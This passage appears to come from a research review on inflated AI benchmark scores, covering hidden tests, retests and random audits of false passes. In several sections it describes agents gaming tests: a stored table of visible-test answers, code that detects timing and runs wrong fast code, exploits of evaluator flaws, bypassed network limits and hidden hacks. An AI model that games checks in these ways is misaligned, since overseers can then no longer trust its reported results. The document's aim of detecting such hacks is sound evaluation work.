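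The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of producing acceptable changes. But it would be a mistake to read a test score as the share of real problems that a model can fix without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, for example, was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

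### Visible and hidden tests

Maintainer review is expensive, so other researchers have used extra tests to find solutions that pass the original tests but don't fully work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. For example, a database might have to join two tables, group the results and filter them in a single query.

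Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces could not exchange the information they needed. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points each time the reference program was ten times longer, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

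Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they classified. In the most blatant one, the agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. Instead, it used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software that chose between versions kept the table because its visible score was higher.

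A program can score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones without any cheating, as a different compiler did. Claude Opus 4.6 had built it under human supervision, using an established collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected, a behavior the original collection never tested.

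Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, but in Cursor's audit the newer Claude models gained more from leaked fixes than the older one. More capable models may make fewer honest mistakes that weak tests miss, while getting better at finding answers they were not meant to see. If so, the overall rate of false passes could stay the same while its causes change. The evidence that models are getting better at finding such answers is thin, because the GPT models in Cursor's tests did not show the same increase.

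### New tests for old passes

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,487 passing runs on five coding benchmarks by writing new tests for each run. An AI agent listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the submitted code might have missed, and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the official solution passed it and the submitted code failed it. A second agent then rejected tests for anything the description had not required.

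| Benchmark | Passes checked | Passes refuted | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

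DeepSWE, whose developers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, supplied most of the passes. Without it, the share of passes refuted would be 18.6%. Yao and colleagues did not look for valid work among the failed runs, so their correction can only lower scores.

In one refuted pass, the task was to make a music server store the locations of album images. The model added a field for them to the program but never created the matching database column. The only test that counted checked whether the server had detected a file called `cover.jpg`, which didn't require a database. It makes sense to subtract this whole pass from the score because the submitted program does not work. Subtracting every copied fix in Cursor's audit would measure something different, since much of that code worked and the model could often have written its own.

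Other cases are harder to classify. One task asked for a count of records that the program could not delete. The model's code always returned 1, which matched the official test because it contained exactly one such record. This looks like a hack, but the task description mentioned "one failure", so Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent. They refuted the pass because the code also failed to move records it should have moved.

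The result can depend greatly on what counts as a wrong solution. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), AI models reviewed 1,344 passing DeepSWE submissions and judged 12 (0.9%) to be wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues refuted, even allowing for differences in the runs. Reviewers may miss faults that only a new test would reveal, but such tests may also fail programs over details that few users would care about.

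Another of Rajan's audits suggests how much such judgements matter. In 873 training examples that had passed their tests, 19.4% of the submissions behaved differently from the official fix in a situation that the task described. An AI reviewer assessed those differences and judged only 6.9% of all the submissions to be wrong. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as the order or format of the output.

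### Prompts, sealed tools and older models

The size of any drop depends partly on what evaluators tell the model. Jain notes that models tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat. A stricter prompt could therefore reduce score inflation without any change to the model.

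Strict wording can also discourage useful work. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) describes a comparison by Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in more than 80% of their DeepSWE runs, but in only 28% and 18% of their SWE-Bench Pro runs. Datacurve suggests this may be because SWE-Bench Pro's prompt tells agents not to modify any tests.

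Sealing the environment is open to a similar objection, because programmers legitimately use the internet and a project's history. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) treats access to the history as part of a realistic setting and its removal as part of an adverse one. Some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost may therefore reflect lost documentation rather than lost answers. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions, which is evidence against this being the main cause. But a newer model may make better use of documentation, and so lose more without it.

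*DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write software documentation, blocks internet access while accepting that it can help with such work. In an earlier version, 31% of runs retrieved the original change the task was based on, and another 6% copied from other agents on the same machine. Jain accepts that open access is appropriate for measuring how well agents use everything around a codebase. Evaluators can leave access open without this conflict if they use problems whose solutions have never been public.

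Age is a more serious limitation for the maintainer study, whose newest model dates from 2025. METR found that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best of their time. The study therefore gives little basis for estimating the gap between the two scores today. Yao and colleagues' results for 2026 models suggest that weak tests are still a problem, although that study measured missed requirements rather than whether a maintainer would accept the code.

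In November 2026 METR also updated the tests behind its time horizons, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should make high time horizons easier to measure, but METR will still have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated.

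Rajan lists the coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* among the projects that strengthen tests or correct unearned passes. For another revision, SWE-bench Pro V2, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the original 731 tasks. Rajan then had an AI model attack 100 tasks from the revised version, and 23 of them still accepted a wrong solution. This is the share of sampled tasks where a false pass is possible, so it cannot be subtracted from any model's score.

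## When is a sudden improvement a reason to investigate?

Writing new tests for every pass, as Yao and colleagues did, is a lot of work, so evaluators often begin with the scores that have changed most. Data analysts have an adage for such scores, Twyman's law, named after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman. It holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. The adage doesn't say how to find out which figures are wrong. Four signals help, although each can also have an innocent cause:

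| Signal | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| A result beyond a physical or logical limit | Someone calculated the limit wrongly |
| A gain on one metric but not on related ones | The change really affects only one thing |
| A gain that disappears on fresh tests | The fresh tests are harder, or measure something else |
| A jump with no known cause | Nobody has found the cause yet |

### Results beyond a limit

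Arithmetic is sometimes enough to show that a result is false. Suppose a program has to read 4 GB of data over a link that carries 2 TB per second. This takes at least 4 ÷ 2,000 seconds, or 2 milliseconds (ms). If a benchmark reports a time of 0.1 ms, the link would have to be 20 times as fast as it is. Either the program did not read all the data, the timer missed some of the work, or one of the figures used to calculate the limit is wrong.

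The calculations themselves also take time. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chipmaker Nvidia, therefore use the larger of two times as the limit:

minimum time = max(calculations ÷ calculations per second, bytes ÷ bytes per second).

If the program also had to do 10 trillion calculations on a chip that can do 1,000 trillion per second, its minimum time would be 10 ms instead of 2.

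SOL-ExecBench tests kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. When a kernel runs faster than its calculated minimum time, Lin and colleagues inspect the kernel for reward hacking and recheck the minimum. Their software calculates the minimum from only the size of the data, so it doesn't account for legitimate shortcuts that depend on the values, such as skipping repeated numbers.

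A large speedup is a much weaker reason to investigate than a runtime below the minimum possible, because a speedup depends on how slow the old program was. Across the benchmark, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over the standard version and how far its runtime was from the minimum. A kernel can be ten times as fast as the standard version and still take more than ten times the minimum possible time.

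But most fake gains don't break the limit. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, another Nvidia team (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) flagged every kernel that ran more than 10% faster than its limit allowed, and few kernels were that fast. If the physical minimum is 2 ms and a program that does all the work takes 20 ms, a kernel that skips most of the work and finishes in 5 ms gets a fake fourfold speedup while staying above the minimum.

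The team therefore also gave an AI reviewer a description of what each kernel should do, and used a third check to reject kernels that only called existing library functions. In one setup with GPT-5.2, the average speedup fell from 5.34 times before these checks to 2.85 times after them, and reward hacks accounted for most of the difference. The lower figure depends on the AI reviewer's judgement. Hari and colleagues also noticed that once an agent had found a hack, its later attempts tended to inherit it, so the attempt in which the runtime first dropped is the one to read.

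In one of their problems, a correct answer could still be a false success. The program had to multiply large matrices, take a maximum, subtract an average and apply a final function, but a mistake in the problem meant the result was always zero. Models often noticed this and wrote a kernel that skipped the multiplication and output zeros. That is arguably a valid optimisation, but it isn't evidence that the model can write a fast multiplication, so the team left the problem out.

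Limits can also be logical. For example, GPT-5.2 passed SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In METR's o3 example, the program disabled the timing and seemed to finish almost instantly, at a speed that would probably have broken a physical limit.

### Sakana AI's speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes and improves kernels. The company reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, compared with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, but the median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

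Outsiders tried to verify the speedups Sakana AI had claimed and could not. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the software that evaluated the kernels, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The kernels had counted as correct and fast because the same faulty software had checked them all.

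Sakana AI published an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which others could then check. Hari and colleagues took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 57 problems and had an AI reviewer read it. If the reviewer rejected the kernel, they moved on to the next fastest. The reviewer read 450 kernels and accepted one for 52 of the 57 problems. By Sakana AI's own timings, the accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch. This is a rough estimate, because Hari and colleagues were comparing the archive with their own system and did not rerun the kernels.

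Sakana AI's researchers later examined the underlying benchmark, KernelBench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

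In some of the faulty tasks, the correct outputs were very small numbers. If every correct output is around 0.00001 and the checker tolerates errors of 0.0001, a kernel that outputs only zeros will pass. In other faulty tasks, the correct output hardly changed between test inputs, so a kernel could pass by returning nearly the same answer every time.

A few fake results can dominate an average. If 49 kernels bring no improvement and one has a fake speedup of 100 times, the average speedup is almost 3 times, while the median is exactly 1. Comparing the two is quick, and a large gap is a reason to look at the extreme results first.

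### Gains that related metrics do not share

Companies that run websites test changes by randomly dividing users between an old and a new version. They have more experience than AI developers with improvements that turn out to be false, and some of that experience applies to AI. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft used both query share and revenue to measure Bing's long-term progress.

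Users had to search again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were worse. The numbers were accurate, so rerunning the experiment would have reproduced them. The mistake was treating them as signs of a better search engine.

Kohavi and colleagues made this visible by splitting the total number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

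The experiment's design fixes the number of users. Satisfied users should come back more often, which raises sessions per user, but they should need fewer queries in each session. A rise in total queries is therefore good news only if it comes from more sessions. AI developers could split their totals similarly. If users send more messages to a chatbot, they may be returning more often or rephrasing a question the chatbot failed to answer.

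In another experiment, a change slowed Bing down slightly, yet users seemed to click more. The jump had no plausible cause, since people usually click less on slower pages. It turned out that browsers reported each click by sending a small request to the server, and some, such as Safari, often cancelled the request when the user left the page. The delay gave more of these requests time to arrive, so the server recorded more clicks, though users may not have clicked more.

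The team could check this explanation. Internet Explorer did not cancel the requests, so a false gain should appear only in the other browsers. A proposed cause for a jump in an AI system's score is more convincing if it also implies where there should be no gain. For instance, if a model improved because of better training in mathematics, its score on history questions should hardly have moved.

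A simpler check compares the number of users in each group with the number expected. Suppose a company assigns a million users to two versions with equal probability and finds 502,000 in one group and 498,000 in the other. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large only about once in 16,000 experiments. Something is probably removing users from one group, such as a crash that prevents the new version from recording their visits, and the remaining users may be the ones for whom it worked.

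For a benchmark, the equivalent is to check that both models' scores cover the same number of runs. A model that passes 540 of 1,000 runs scores 54%. If 100 of its failed runs crashed and someone left them out, its score rises to 60%.

Microsoft also ran experiments in which both groups saw the same version. These should show a statistically significant difference only about 5% of the time, and a higher rate suggests a fault in the testing system. An AI evaluator can do the same by testing one model twice under different names. Early results can also be misleading. In a 21-day experiment on a change that does nothing, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of the final results.

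Reruns can still mislead if they reuse the same material, such as the same group of users. Some of Bing's surprising effects disappeared when Kohavi and colleagues repeated the experiment with more users. They traced such effects to Bing's practice of reusing groups of users whose behavior was still affected by an earlier experiment. Three months after one bad bug, the behavior of the group it affected had not fully returned to normal.

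### Fast programs that fail on other inputs

*GSO* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 105 tasks in which a model has to make real software run faster. A solution succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of an expert's speedup. Solutions faster than the expert's are evidence against memorisation, as the paper suggests, because a model cannot have copied them from the expert. However, a model could also beat the expert by cheating.

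GSO's developers later added a detector for fake gains. When a solution passes the tests, GPT-5 receives the tests, the expert's changes, the model's changes and a rubric that distinguishes improvements from hacks. It judges the case several times independently, and the majority verdict decides the result. The developers refined the rubric by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand.

On average, the detector classified about 30% of the models' attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, but the speed requirement blocked most of these, leaving between 1% and 5%, depending on the model. As with CAISI's figures, false successes make up a larger share of successes than of attempts. If a model succeeded on 15% of the tasks and 3% of its attempts were successful hacks, a fifth of its successes would be false. When the developers adjusted the scores, o3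 dropped from second place to sixth.

One of the hacks was in code that selects rows from a dataset. Consecutive rows can be read much faster than scattered ones, so the program first checks whether the requested row numbers are consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the full check with one that looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check because those three numbers match a consecutive sequence, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random numbers and missed the mistake, which one new test with a gap between the checked positions would have exposed.

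Other hacks make a program behave differently depending on how it is being tested. The program can inspect which code called it to find out whether it is being timed or checked for correctness, and run a fast but wrong version only when it is being timed. *PerfAgent* (2026) compares GSO's detector with one from another benchmark, SWE-fficiency, that was built to catch this trick. SWE-fficiency's detector missed common hacks that GSO's judge was better at finding, but it was still useful for catching this one, so *PerfAgent* combines the two.

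### The Chicago retests

The strongest test of whether suspicious gains are false comes from schools. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports an experiment in Chicago, where test results decided which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school. Some teachers raised scores by changing answer sheets or giving pupils the answers.

The school district already retested about 100 classes a year, and in recent years it had concentrated on those with the largest gains. But large gains could not distinguish cheating teachers from excellent ones before the retest, because both produce them. Jacob and Levitt added a second signal, the pattern of answers. Their algorithm looked for identical blocks of answers shared by many pupils in a class, unusually similar answers overall and on particular questions, and pupils who got hard questions right but easy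 ones wrong.

In spring 2002 the district let the researchers help choose which classes to retest. They predicted in advance that scores would fall sharply in the classes suspected of cheating and hardly change in two comparison groups, one with large gains but no suspicious answers and one chosen at random. Three to four weeks after the first test, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely.

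The table shows the average gain since spring 2001, first on the original test and then on the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. Jacob and Levitt combined the two subjects for the random classes, so those figures appear twice.

| Classes | Number retested | Reading, original | Reading, retest | Maths, original | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
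| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | 19.4 | not retested | not retested |
| Large gains only | 17 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than half of their gain in reading, while the classes with large gains but ordinary answers lost none of theirs. More than 80% of the most suspicious classes fell by over 7 points, the largest fall among the 17 classes in the other group.

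Part of a fall like this could occur because classes with exceptional scores have often been lucky, and the luck doesn't repeat on the retest. The maths results are the best evidence against this explanation, because the two groups with large gains started almost level, at 30.0 and 28.8 points, but the suspicious group then lost 10.7 points and the other lost 3.3. Pupils may also have tried less hard on the retest, because staff told them that it didn't count. But that applied to every group, and the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points.

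The retests also showed that the best sign a class's score would fall was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Identical blocks of answers were a poor sign, although they look much more incriminating. Likewise, the signs of cheating that evaluators of AI systems can most easily recognise in a transcript may not be the most reliable.

The experiment has limits. Jacob and Levitt were testing their own algorithm, they did not apply strict cutoffs when sorting classes into groups, and a few principals and parents refused the retest. The suspicious classes also still showed slightly above-average gains in maths on the retest, probably because the algorithm flagged some classes that had really improved.

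Even so, the design would work well for AI. An evaluator could write new tasks of the same kind and give them to the model whose score jumped, to another model with a large gain but no suspicious signs, and to several models chosen at random. If every model scores lower, the new tasks are probably harder, but if only the first model does, its gain was probably false. The evaluator would also need to block old exploits, as Chicago did by guarding the answer sheets.

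### Real breakthroughs look suspicious too

AI systems have recently made many real breakthroughs, and a team that dismissed every surprising result would have dismissed those too. How often Twyman's law is right depends on how common real jumps are. Suppose that 1 in 100 changes to a system really doubles its score, and 2 in 100 introduce a fault that makes the score appear to double. Then two-thirds of the apparent doublings are false. If progress speeds up and 10 in 100 changes really double the score, while the fault rate stays the same, only one-sixth are false.

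However, faults may become more common at the same time. Hari and colleagues detected more hacking by more capable models. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models they tested, produced most of the kernels that just returned a stored answer.

A suspicious gain is therefore a reason to replicate the result, without presuming that anyone cheated. In Chicago, the retest helped the teachers of the 17 classes with large gains and ordinary answers by giving them evidence the original scores couldn't provide. The district waited for the retest before investigating 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a year's progress on average. Investigators examined erasures on the answer sheets and visited the schools. Chalkbeat's *As pressure grows to raise scores, how do districts spot cheating?* (2004) reports that several people resigned.

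A useful replication changes whatever might have caused a false gain. If the team suspects luck, it can run the same test again. If it suspects the model has seen the answers, it needs new tasks, and if it suspects the grader, it needs a different grader or a person to examine the work. A rerun would not have exposed the Bing bug, which required a different metric. When a computer has checked a mathematical proof, the team mainly needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about.

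Routinely checking every record-setting result also makes the check less of an accusation. Lin and colleagues have a person review every kernel that might become the new standard for comparison, whether or not anything looks wrong. Sudden drops need checking too, since checking only sudden gains would bias a team's average results downwards.

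## What do random audits add to checks on suspicious results?

Checks on suspicious results will miss a false pass that causes no jump in the score, breaks no limit and looks ordinary to a monitor. A random audit can still find it, because every pass has a known chance of being selected. Random selection also lets a team estimate how much its targeted checks miss, and it may discourage cheating by people who know that any of their work could be audited.

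### How many transcripts to read

If a share r of all transcripts contain a hack, the chance that n randomly drawn transcripts include at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

With a hack rate of 0.5% and 300 transcripts, this comes to 78%. The chance falls quickly as hacks become rarer:

| Share of transcripts with a hack | Chance that 300 include at least one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
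| 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

A random sample with no hacks also puts an upper limit on the hack rate. If a reader finds none in 300 transcripts, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one hack in about 95% of such samples. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts read.

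Some hacks in training are too rare for people to find by reading random episodes. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, describes a model that occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A person reading 300 random episodes would have had about a 3% chance of seeing a success. Anthropic used summarisation tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts, enough to contain dozens of successes at that rate.

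More common faults take very little reading to find. Some of Anthropic's graders were mistakenly able to read the model's private reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argues that someone who read the exact input to the reward function in 100 random samples would probably have caught this, if they had been told to look for exposed reasoning. At a rate of 8%, the chance that none of the 100 samples contained the fault would have been about 1 in 4,000. But the reader still has to recognise the fault. If a reader recognises only 80% of hacks, the chance of finding one in the 300 transcripts falls from 78% to 70%, and a clean result puts the upper limit on the hack rate at 1.25% instead of 1%.

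The chance of finding a hack also depends on how the auditor samples episodes. Suppose training uses 200 environments of equal size and the model hacks every episode in one of them, for an overall rate of 0.5%. An auditor who draws 300 episodes at random from the whole collection has a 78% chance of finding a hack. An auditor who saves effort by picking 30 environments at random and reading ten episodes from each has only a 15% chance, because this audit finds a hack only if the bad environment is among the 30.

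### Estimating what the flags miss

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 passes and a monitor flags 500 of them. People read all 500 and find that 100 are false. They then draw 300 of the 9,500 unflagged passes at random and find three false ones, or 1%. If 1% of all the unflagged passes are false, there are 95 of them, so the estimated total is

100 + 9,500 × 3/300 = 195.

That is almost twice what the targeted check found. The monitor therefore caught only about half of the false passes, which nobody could have learned from its flags.

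The estimate is rough because it relies on only three cases. The 95% confidence interval for the rate among unflagged passes runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the total between about 120 and 375. Reading 1,200 unflagged passes and finding 12 false ones would give the same estimate with a range of about 150 to 265. Even the rough estimate is useful to a team that had assumed its monitor caught nearly everything.

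The calculation works only if the unflagged passes that people read were chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which develops the statistics for a similar design, separates what the labels alone establish from what the random draw adds. In this example, people have read 800 passes and found 103 false ones. From those labels alone, the evaluator can conclude only that the total number of false passes is between 103 and 9,303, because any of the other 9,200 could be false. The evaluator also has to weight each group by its size. Flagged passes make up most of the readings but only a twentieth of the collection, so pooling all 800 readings would give an estimate of 13% false instead of about 2%.

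If people had ignored the flags and read 800 passes drawn at random from all 10,000, they would have estimated the total number of false passes more precisely than by reading every flagged pass, with a standard error of about 47 instead of 54. But they would have found only about 16 false passes to correct, compared with 103. A team can use the flags to find scores to fix and the random sample to estimate how many more need fixing.

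Evaluators can learn more from the same reading time by selecting suspicious passes more often while still sampling the others. Suppose a suspicious-looking pass has a 1-in-10 chance of selection and a clean-looking one has a 1-in-100 chance. Each false pass found in the suspicious group then adds 10 to the estimated number of false passes, and each one found in the clean group adds 100. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that plain random sampling gives unbiased but highly variable estimates when defects are rare, which is the reason to favour suspicious cases. It also warns that poor suspicion scores can make the weighted estimates unstable. In this example, finding a single false pass that looked clean would raise the estimate by 100.

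Some evidence suggests that AI judges miss many defects in runs that succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in an agent's work when its final answer was correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which compares an AI judge with human reviewers on agents that handle transactions, argues that a judge's measured miss rate should be used to correct the reported quality, not just be listed beside it. In the example above, this correction would subtract 195 passes from the score, even though the team can identify only 103 of them.

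### Random samples in AI evaluations

METR did something similar on a small scale when it read 15 of its classifier's top cases and 10 random ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to the full design. Its researchers used an AI scanner to look for violations and aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They chose this over a simple random sample because they expected real violations to be rare. Even so, they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught had wide confidence intervals.

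*HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare administration, had people recheck 30 subtasks that an AI judge had passed and 30 that it had failed. Two people reviewed each subtask without seeing the judge's verdict, and 112 of the 120 reviews (93.3%) agreed with the judge. This overall rate doesn't separate mistaken passes, the error that matters most here, from mistaken failures. Depending on how the eight disagreements were split, anywhere from 0% to 13% of the reviews of passed subtasks contradicted the judge.

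Two other papers drew random samples regardless of the verdict. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) rechecked a random 20% of its scored results and confirmed 261 of 272. The other 11 were matters of degree, and the judges had generally been too strict. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 randomly chosen runs by coding agents. AI judges agreed well with the human labels on whether an agent had left its environment intact, but had more trouble judging whether it had followed its instructions, because that required tracking everything the agent did over a long log.

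The smallest sample is in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), where a person checked ten transcripts for each of three judges without knowing the verdicts. The person agreed with one judge on only seven of the ten. The researchers concluded that the person had misread the rubric, and they kept the judge's verdicts. They may be right, but ten transcripts are too few to tell, and the researchers meant the sample to reveal only serious errors.

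Checking every flag from an AI reviewer by hand removes false alarms, but it cannot reveal the hacks that the reviewer missed. People did this for *OWE-Bench* and for *RSI-Master* (2026), in which GPT-6 audits AI agents that run experiments to improve models.

A small benchmark can audit every run instead of a sample. PostTrainBench published its auditors' rulings on 90 of its 91 runs, including runs they cleared. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used those rulings to test its own detector, which flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the script that prepared the training data was not in the record the detector read.

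Most of these samples were used to test an AI judge, not to estimate how many passes were false. AI developers can read randomly chosen transcripts without publishing anything, so it is unclear how many do. Anthropic's published figures for Mythos 5.1 are based on samples that another Claude model read, so they leave out anything that model missed.

### When hacking stops paying

Random audits can also prevent cheating, if the chance of an audit makes cheating a bad bet. Suppose that a successful hack is worth H, honest work is worth L on average, and a hack that an audit catches costs a penalty of P. If the probability of an audit is a, a hack is worth (1 − a)H − aP on average. This is less than L when

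a > (H − L) / (H + P).

For example, suppose a contractor earns 10 from faked work and 6 from honest work, but loses 10 if an auditor catches the fake. Faking stops paying when auditors check more than 4/20, or 20%, of the jobs. If the penalty rises to 70, the threshold falls to 5%. These rates are high enough only if an audit always exposes a fake. If auditors recognise only half of the fakes, they have to check twice as many jobs.

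Random audits deter a person only if that person knows about them, believes that detected cheating will be penalized, and compares cheating with honest work before acting. Announcing the audits can then be enough to deter cheating before anyone has carried one out.

Audits affect a model in training through its rewards, so the model does not need to be told about them. Whether a large penalty can make up for rare audits depends on the training procedure. In the earlier group of eight attempts, where the hack scored 1 and the honest attempts 0, the formula gives a threshold of 5% for a penalty of 19. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the hack's advantage is +2.65 if nobody audits it and −2.65 if somebody does, however large the penalty. Its average advantage is 2.65 × (1 − 2a), so auditors would have to check more than half of the episodes for training to discourage the hack.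 A method that only subtracts the group's average reward would preserve the effect of a large penalty.

Random selection keeps the model from learning which episodes an auditor will read, but the model can still learn to hide its hacks, as the one in Baker and colleagues' experiment did. After training, an audit no longer changes the model. It could deter hacking only if the model took the chance of an audit into account, for instance because its instructions mentioned audits.

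The evidence that audits deter comes from field experiments outside AI. It applies more directly to the people who build and test AI systems than to the models, because those people can respond to an announced audit much as contractors and taxpayers do.

### Road building in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited and that the auditors would present the results at a public village meeting.

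To measure theft, Olken estimated what each road had really cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost without theft. The estimates left 27.7% of reported spending unexplained in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit.

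The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The drop of 8.5 percentage points just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one way of analysing the data reduces it to 4.8 points. When Olken included smaller structures such as culverts and retaining walls, the drop was about 9 points in every version of the analysis and was statistically significant.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visits. Villages that the auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, and the engineers took their measurements before the final audits began. The auditors found irregularities in 90% of villages, mostly procedural faults such as missing receipts or improper tendering, but they rarely found proof of theft. Judging the audits by the thefts they exposed would therefore miss most of their deterrent effect.

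That weakness may explain why nearly a fifth of the spending was still missing when an audit was certain. In the formula, an audit probability of 100% does little if the chance of detection and punishment remains low. Olken found the largest effect in villages whose head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. The estimated share of missing spending there fell to 6%.

Some of the misconduct may have moved to where the auditors did not look. They did not check who got the jobs, and in the audited villages relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road (the overall average was 30%). Olken considers favouritism the more likely explanation, though officials may have had innocent reasons for hiring relatives. AI developers who expected audits of their test transcripts could similarly move their shortcuts elsewhere, for example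 into the choice of training data.

The experiment compared guaranteed audits with rare ones and did not test any probability in between. Olken suspects that auditing 25% or 50% of villages might achieve most of the benefit.

### Tax audits in Denmark

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that varied the stated probability of an audit, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of the sample and did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly selected people from both halves received letters warning of an audit.

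Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited reported substantially more income the next time, presumably because they now thought detection was more likely. The letters also raised reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher probability of an audit. This is what the formula predicts for people who know the odds and care about the penalty.

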